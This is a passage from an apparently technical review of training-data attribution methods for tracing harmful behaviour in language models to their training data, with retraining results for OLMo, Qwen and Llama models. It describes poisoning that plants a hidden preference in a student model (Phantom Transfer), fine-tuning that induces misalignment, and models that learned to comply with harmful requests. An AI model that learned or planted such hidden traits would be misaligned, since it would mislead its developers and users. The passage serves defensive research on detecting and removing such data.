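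The formula assumes that fine-tuning minimizes its loss plus a penalty, $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{pt}}\|^2$, for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Without such a penalty, a fine-tuning loss with a single minimum would lead to the same parameters from any starting point, and pretraining would have no lasting influence. With the penalty, the share of a shift that survives in a direction with fine-tuning curvature μ is

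$$\frac{\alpha}{\mu+\alpha}$$

The score leaves out the constant α in the numerator, which doesn't affect the ranking. When α = 10⁻⁴, about 1% of the shift survives if the curvature is 0.01, and about 99% survives if it is 10⁻⁶. A pretraining document can therefore keep its influence only where the fine-tuning data hardly constrains the model.

Developers usually fine-tune without this penalty. Bao and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that fine-tuning moved the weight vectors of two open models by at most 8% of their length, so the penalty would have added little to the loss. This evidence covers only where fine-tuning ended, but the formula also requires a shift in the pretrained parameters to carry over to the fine-tuned model as it would with the penalty. They did not test this. Small weight changes also don't guarantee nearly linear behaviour, as the RoBERTa experiments of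 Rahimi Afzal and colleagues showed.

Bao and colleagues tested the method on fact retrieval with BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned language model with 560 million parameters. The method found more of the supporting sentences than the single-stage version and BM25, but only with very weak damping. At stronger damping, both versions were close to the gradient dot product, as expected. Bao and colleagues didn't remove any pretraining documents and retrain the model.

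Bao and colleagues also applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, a three-billion-parameter model that had answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The top-ranked article stated that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from Kyoto. The article is relevant to the question but contradicts the model's answer, so it is a poor candidate for the cause of the mistake. Its relevance is not strong evidence that the scores are accurate either, because Bao and colleagues had already used text similarity to narrow down the documents they scored.

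SOURCE follows the stages of training more closely and is better supported by retraining experiments, though only for models of up to 120 million parameters. Bao and colleagues could not compare the two methods because no implementation of SOURCE was available to them.

### The largest removals checked by retraining

For fine-tuning, researchers have tested the removal of training data on models with up to eight billion parameters. Tests on models trained from scratch are much smaller, and the larger of these tests measure somewhat different things.

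| Study | Model | Training data | What changed in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | GPT-2-style, from scratch | 2 million tokens | Top 20 to 100 passages removed, for four queries |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, from scratch | 5.6 billion tokens | All sentences with a property removed, chosen by a filter |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 760 million parameters, from scratch | About 15 billion tokens | Whole training set selected with a smaller model's scores |
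| Khaddaj and colleagues | Image classifier, about a billion parameters, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | Random subsets, scored with TRAK |
| Quirke and colleagues | Seven billion parameters, fine-tuned | 130 million tokens | Top 10% of tokens removed, scored with MAGIC |
| *Daunce* | Seven and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned | 20,000 examples | Top-ranked examples removed |

Among these studies, only Berdoz and colleagues removed the pretraining text that an attribution method ranked highest and then retrained a language model from scratch. Their dataset had 2 million tokens. C4 is 80,000 times as large, and OLMo 3's pretraining mix, with about six trillion tokens, is three million times as large.

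## What each kind of safety decision requires of an estimate

Developers seldom have attribution scores that were confirmed by retraining a model as large as theirs, but they still have to decide what to do with the training data. The accuracy they need depends on the decision. A ranking that helps reviewers choose what to read may be useless for deciding that a supplier's dataset is safe.

| Decision | What the estimate has to provide | Costly error | Premises that matter most |
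|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents for people to read | A ranking better than chance | Taking a plausible document for the cause | Tangent model and curvature, both only roughly |
| Removing data before retraining | Group effects of the right sign and rough size | Removing data that held the behaviour back | Additive effects, the right retraining question |
| Naming the cause of an incident | A counterfactual about one particular model | Blaming the wrong data and leaving the real cause in place | Tangent model, curvature, the right retraining question, additive effects |
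| Declaring data harmless | Few missed causes | Overlooking a harmful group | All five |

Suppose again that 3,000 of the 378,000 OLMo preference pairs cause the harmful compliance. Five hundred pairs picked at random contain about four of them. If a ranking's top 500 contains ten times as many, reviewers find about forty and lose some time on the other 460. Errors in the tangent model or the curvature matrix matter little here unless they make the ranking no better than chance, as happened in Li and colleagues' test on Llama-2. A reviewer makes a more serious mistake by stopping the search after finding a pair that looks relevant.

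A developer who removes data and retrains can measure the result, so a bad choice wastes a training run and some useful data. The sign of the removed group's effect matters because some data counteracts the behaviour, and removing it makes the behaviour worse. The size matters when the developer is choosing how much to remove. Forecasting either one means adding up thousands of scores, so the forecast depends mostly on whether effects are additive. If the developer can retrain the large model only once, and tests the removal on a small one first, the forecast also depends on the small model's results carrying over.

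An incident involves one released model, with its own initialization and data order, but TRAK and EK-FAC are better suited to estimating an average over training runs. If ten copies of a document taught the model the behaviour, no method can single out one copy as the cause, because none of them is the cause by itself. Even an exact counterfactual may not settle whether the data caused a particular answer. If the released model gives the harmful answer 30% of the time and a model trained without the suspect data would give it 20% of the time, removing the data would prevent about a third of such answers, but nobody can tell whether the answer in the incident was one of them.

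Declaring data harmless is the hardest of the four decisions. A method that finds 99% of the 3,000 harmful pairs still misses 30. An example can also score near zero because it is redundant or because the model already fits it closely. Clarke and colleagues showed that examples with little effect in one training set can be harmful in another.

### Removing preference data from OLMo's training

Goodfire's main ranking of the OLMo 2 preference pairs used a probe rather than an influence function. The probe is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the change in behaviour. To build it, Goodfire took 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference training and answered after it. They ran both responses to each request through the earlier checkpoint, subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's, and averaged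 the differences. For each preference pair, they then subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pair highly if the difference pointed in the same direction as the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

They then changed the data and repeated preference training. The table gives the reduction in harmful answers relative to a model retrained on the unmodified data.

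| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following, no increase in needless refusals |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

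Goodfire measured the group's effect directly and checked what else changed, which is good support for a decision to remove data but weaker support for naming a cause. After Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, more than a third of the behaviour remained, and the experiment doesn't show which of those pairs mattered. Removing whole sources worked best, but it may also have removed the most data. If the 20 models had contributed equally, four of them would account for about 76,000 pairs.

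Goodfire compared the probe with random removal, a language model that rated the toxicity of each answer, and LESS, a gradient-based method they adapted to preference data. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's selection reduced the behaviour most. At the smallest removal size, the language model and LESS both did better than the probe. A developer who wants to delete as little data as possible might therefore choose a different method from one who can spare 8% of it.

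Applying the probe to all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 requests, Goodfire generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction. It then had to grade about 3.2 million answers. At the language model's price per answer, the grading alone would cost around $2,000. The probe therefore saves money only if a developer already has examples of the behaviour or can reuse the probe.

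Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* applied a related idea to Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3, before any training. The researchers ran the data through a model whose internal concepts they could interpret, and predicted which concepts the preferences would strengthen or weaken. These predictions explained about 90% of the variance in what models learned. The method therefore predicts well what the whole dataset teaches, but this result doesn't measure whether it finds the right pairs to remove.

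The repairs were less consistent than the predictions. Preference training had made models more willing to answer harmful requests framed as fiction, and retraining on the debugged data removed this problem while keeping the benchmark gains. Ai2 describes the result more cautiously, saying that Goodfire traced part of the regression to individual pairs. Two other problems weakened but persisted. Models still invented more web links than before preference training and still flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. In both cases Goodfire had found a relevant cluster of data, which is enough for a reviewer to start reading. However, changing the data or the training did not fully undo the behaviour.

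Goodfire also planted a problem by adding goblins to some of the answers. This led the model to mention goblins in about half of its responses, and Goodfire's method found and removed the effect. Planting problems is the only direct way to count the causes a method misses, although goblins are easier to recognize than most things a developer would worry about.

### Ranking data that is all harmful

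The test by Jaburi and colleagues that Quirke and colleagues cite has since grown into a larger study. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. Every example was harmful, so a perfect detector of harmful text could not have distinguished between them. They tested whether some examples contributed more than others to misaligned answers on unrelated topics.

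Their query uses many answers rather than one. They sampled ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions, had another model grade them, and subtracted each question's average grade. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its centred grade. Features common to all the answers, such as fluent English, largely cancel, leaving the contrast between better and worse answers.

Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for every removal, with four initializations and three data orders. The table gives the approximate results for career advice when they removed 20% of the data.

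| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Highest influence (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| Lowest influence (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The repeated runs were needed to detect a difference of five points. A rate of 45% measured on 440 answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 3.4 points, before counting any training randomness. With 12 runs on each side, that standard error falls to about 1 point.

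The ranking had the right sign at both ends, and repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant hardly changed the results. The simple cosine between gradients did almost as well as EK-FAC. But a drop from 45% to 40% would not make the model acceptable, so in this case a developer should discard the whole dataset.

The study also gives strong evidence against using low scores to declare data safe. Training on only 5% of the examples, about 300, led to misaligned answers between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the examples chosen, compared with less than 5% for the original model. Even low-influence examples made a model misaligned when it trained on them alone. Training on a random 5% gave slightly more misalignment than training on everything, so deleting the other 95% of the harmful data did not help, although a sum of individual effects would predict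 a large improvement.

As a side effect, training on the 20% of examples with the lowest influence reduced wrong advice within the original topic from about 95% to just under 80%. Some of these examples may teach the narrow task poorly.

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether scores carry over between models, which developers rely on when they use a small model to choose data for a large one. Scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. When they retrained OLMo on data filtered with another model's scores, the gap between removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Even within the same family, scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 recovered only half of the gap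 for the seven-billion-parameter version.

### Queries based on concepts

Averaging over graded answers is one way to define a broad behaviour such as malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, define it inside the model. They choose a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer that represents a concept, such as "evil", and use the activation along that direction as the query. With $a(x)$ for the layer's activations on a test input $x$, the score of a training example $z$ is, up to its sign,

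$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^{\top}a(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The score uses the same curvature matrix and training gradient as an ordinary influence function and changes only the query, so it depends on the same assumptions about linearity and additive effects. It also assumes that the chosen direction tracks the behaviour and continues to do so after retraining.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the score in two steps. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix leaves

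$$v^{\top}\,J_x\,J_z^{\top}\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

where $J_x$ and $J_z$ contain the gradients of the activations with respect to the parameters. The product $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ is a tangent kernel for the layer's activations. Replacing it with the identity as well leaves $v^{\top}\nabla_a L(z)$, which compares the direction with what the loss on $z$ asks of the activations. Approximating that gradient by the difference between the training answer's activations and those of the model's own answer gives a method called Projection Difference. Vector Filter goes further and uses only the training answer's activations. Neither method contains a tangent kernel, so their successes are not evidence that the network behaves like its tangent model.

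Vector Filter and Projection Difference are much faster, however. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 seconds with Projection Difference and about 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence or an ordinary influence function, not counting the time to estimate the curvature matrix. At these rates, scoring 378,000 examples would take 6 hours with Vector Filter and 123 hours with Concept Influence or an ordinary influence function.

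Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrained. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The fast methods did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all in a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which do not resemble malice.

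The concept query also gave reviewers more relevant training data to read. For an answer that recommended violent revenge and mentioned legal details in passing, ordinary influence functions pointed to data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to data about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

On real data, the ranking of the methods changed. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter considered safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Any small subset would give some of that improvement, since evil scores were lower with less training data throughout the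 experiment. But Vector Filter needed the least compute and gave the best model here, so a developer should have a good reason before using twenty times as much compute for gradients.

### Traits spread across the training data

Reading documents helps less when no document visibly contains the behaviour, as with the inherited traits that Rosser and colleagues studied in *GhostBusters*. Their data came from an earlier experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a teacher model was told to favour some entity, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, while answering ordinary prompts. A student model trained on the answers picked up the preference.

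Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written commentary on the study, reports that the researchers replaced 1% of the poisoned documents, retrained the student, and measured how often it mentioned the entity. They could replace suspect answers instead of deleting them because each poisoned answer had a clean counterpart.

| Method for choosing the 1% | Mention rate |
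|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

SwapMagic is the study's own method and builds on MAGIC, so neither result is evidence for the tangent model. Such a small replacement surprisingly halved the rate, even though the signal is supposedly everywhere. Swapping may explain part of the effect, since it generally worked better than deleting. The effect could also be smaller with another seed.

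Rosser and colleagues also developed GradDiff, which identified the theme of the poison without being given the entity. According to Barlark, the labels GradDiff produced for the four entities were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. Such labels would give an investigator a useful lead but would not be enough to clear a dataset. The researchers call their test unrealistically favourable, and their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative.

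Some traits may also persist no matter which fine-tuning data is removed. One explanation Engels and Nanda consider for the failure of filtering is that a model learns a complete assistant persona in pretraining, and fine-tuning only selects it. Data that identifies the model as a particular assistant could then produce habits that appear nowhere in the fine-tuning set. If so, an accurate score would point to the data that selects the persona, but a reviewer checking that data for the habit would find nothing wrong.

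### Language-model judges and embedding search

A language-model judge reads each training example and rates how likely it is to teach the behaviour. The judge requires no gradients, and reviewers can ask for its reasons. Whether it beats attribution seems to depend on how easy the harmful data is to spot. The table shows how much of the behaviour remained after removing or replacing the examples each method selected.

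| Data and amount changed | No change | Random | Judge or classifier | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice mixed with ordinary conversations, half removed | 18.7% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 12.2% (EK-FAC) |
| Career advice, all of it bad, 20% removed | 45% | 45% | No significant change (WildGuard) | 40% (EK-FAC) |
| Inherited preference, 1% replaced | 63% | 61% | 54% | 37% (MAGIC) |

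In the mixture of financial advice and conversations, the judge recognized 97% of the advice, and attribution added nothing. When every example is bad, or none looks bad, reading the examples helps little, but gradients contain information that the text doesn't show.

A method that is worse at recognizing harmful text can still be as good at finding the text that matters most. Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiment with half good and half bad advice. Given one example of each, WildGuard rated the bad one as more harmful 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC ranked it higher 92% of the time. Yet filtering with EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard did.

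Embedding search finds texts whose vectors lie close to the query's. It takes the least compute for a large corpus, because a developer computes the vectors once and reuses them for every query. It works if the cause resembles the behaviour, but even then the closest texts may not be the most influential, as Gecko's results in Chang and colleagues' pretraining study showed. When a model inherits a preference from training answers about other things, the query and its cause share almost nothing that the search could match.

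Judges and influence scores fail on different data, so a developer can learn something by running a judge first. If removing the data it selects eliminates the behaviour, the developer can stop searching. If the behaviour survives, the remaining cause is probably less visible, and an influence score may then be worth computing.

### Acting on scores without validation

A developer choosing what to read or which removals to test has good reason to use scores even if nobody has validated them on the model in question, because they only have to do better than random choice. If the scores correlate at 0.4 with the true effects of 20 candidate removals, the highest-scoring candidate has an expected effect about 0.75 standard deviations above the average, compared with zero for a random choice and 1.87 for a perfect one. For pretraining data, requiring validation by retraining would in practice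 rule out scores altogether, and investigators would fall back on intuition about which documents look suspicious.

However, an unvalidated score may not improve the odds at all. Li and colleagues' gradient-based scores did worse than chance at finding harmful examples, and Yu and colleagues' results on the same task ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 depending on the method, its loss and how it combined tokens. A developer can't tell from the output that a score has failed, because every ranking has a top ten and a reviewer who expects an explanation will usually find one there. Judges and embedding search are alternatives that often cost less to run, and their mistakes are easier to notice.

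How serious the objection is depends mostly on what happens after the ranking. If someone retrains the model and measures the result, the score only suggested what to test, and its errors waste time. If the ranking is the final evidence, as when a company attributes an incident to a supplier or approves a dataset because nothing scored highly, no later step catches the error. The objection is decisive in those two cases. When the ranking is used to choose examples to read or candidates to test, the objection is a reason to include some random examples and some from a low-compute baseline, so that reviewers can see whether the ranking finds more.

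### A validation pilot

A developer who wants to use attribution scores to decide which training data to remove can first test them on a model small enough to retrain many times, ideally with the same data and at the same training stage. None of the studies above provides a complete template for this test, but Paulo and colleagues come close by using repeated seeds, random removal and a classifier.

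1. **Fix the query.** Write down the test prompts, the grading method and the number to predict, and keep some prompts out of the computation of the scores.
2. **Retrain on random subsets.** One hundred random halves of the data give an LDS, which tests the ranking as a whole.
3. **Retrain on top-ranked removals.** Remove two different amounts of data, since random halves say little about removing a concentrated group.
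4. **Add controls of the same size.** Remove equally many examples at random, and equally many chosen by a cheap baseline such as a judge.
5. **Repeat the seeds.** Train each version eight times, along with eight models on all the data.
6. **Measure side effects.** Run the same tests of general ability and needless refusal on every version.
7. **Set the threshold in advance.** Decide before the first run which results would justify using the scores.

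This requires 100 runs for the random subsets, 48 for the removals (two amounts, three selections, eight seeds) and eight for the full data. At one hour per run, the 156 runs take six and a half days on one machine.

The number of random subsets determines how much the LDS can reveal. For one query, a measured correlation $r$ from $n$ retrained models has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

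The last column of the table converts the interval into the chance that the scores correctly predict which of two random removals has the larger effect, assuming effects and scores follow a normal distribution. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Retrained models | 95% interval for a measured LDS of 0.4 | Correct order for two removals |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 | 52% to 73% |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 | 57% to 69% |
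| 300 | 0.30 to 0.49 | 60% to 66% |

An LDS of 0.4 measured with 30 models is compatible with scores that are almost useless. Averaging over many queries narrows the interval, but less than it would if the queries were independent, because they all share the same retrained models and therefore the same sampling error.

Even with a true correlation of 0.4, the scores account for only about 16% of the variance between removals (0.4 squared), and the typical forecast error is still 92% as large as it would be without them. That is accurate enough for a developer to choose among candidates, but not to promise that harmful answers will fall below a certain rate. Randomness in training may make the measured correlation lower than the true one. If there is as much randomness as Vary and colleagues estimated for GPT-2, and each subset gets one training run, a measured 0.4 corresponds to a true correlation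 of about 0.47.

The threshold might require the lower end of the LDS interval to exceed 0.2. It might also require that removing the top-ranked data beat removing the judge's selection by five percentage points, with at most a one-point loss of general ability. A measured LDS of 0.4 would meet the first requirement with 100 models but not with 30. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because attribution methods have many settings. Someone who tries ten unrelated, worthless rankings on the same 30 models and keeps the best should expect an LDS of almost 0.3 by chance.

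To name the cause of an incident, the developer also needs runs that reproduce the original training run. Retraining without the suspect data, but with the same initialization and data order, tests whether that data caused the released model's behavior. The developer can then repeat the removal with new seeds to check whether the result was peculiar to that run.

Clearing data requires a different pilot, because neither the LDS nor removing the top-ranked data measures how many causes the method misses. The developer can plant harmful behaviours in the data, as Goodfire did with goblins, and check how many the method finds. If it finds all 30 planted behaviours, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted behaviours with no misses. Even then, the limit applies only to problems like the planted ones, in the data mixture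 the developer tested.
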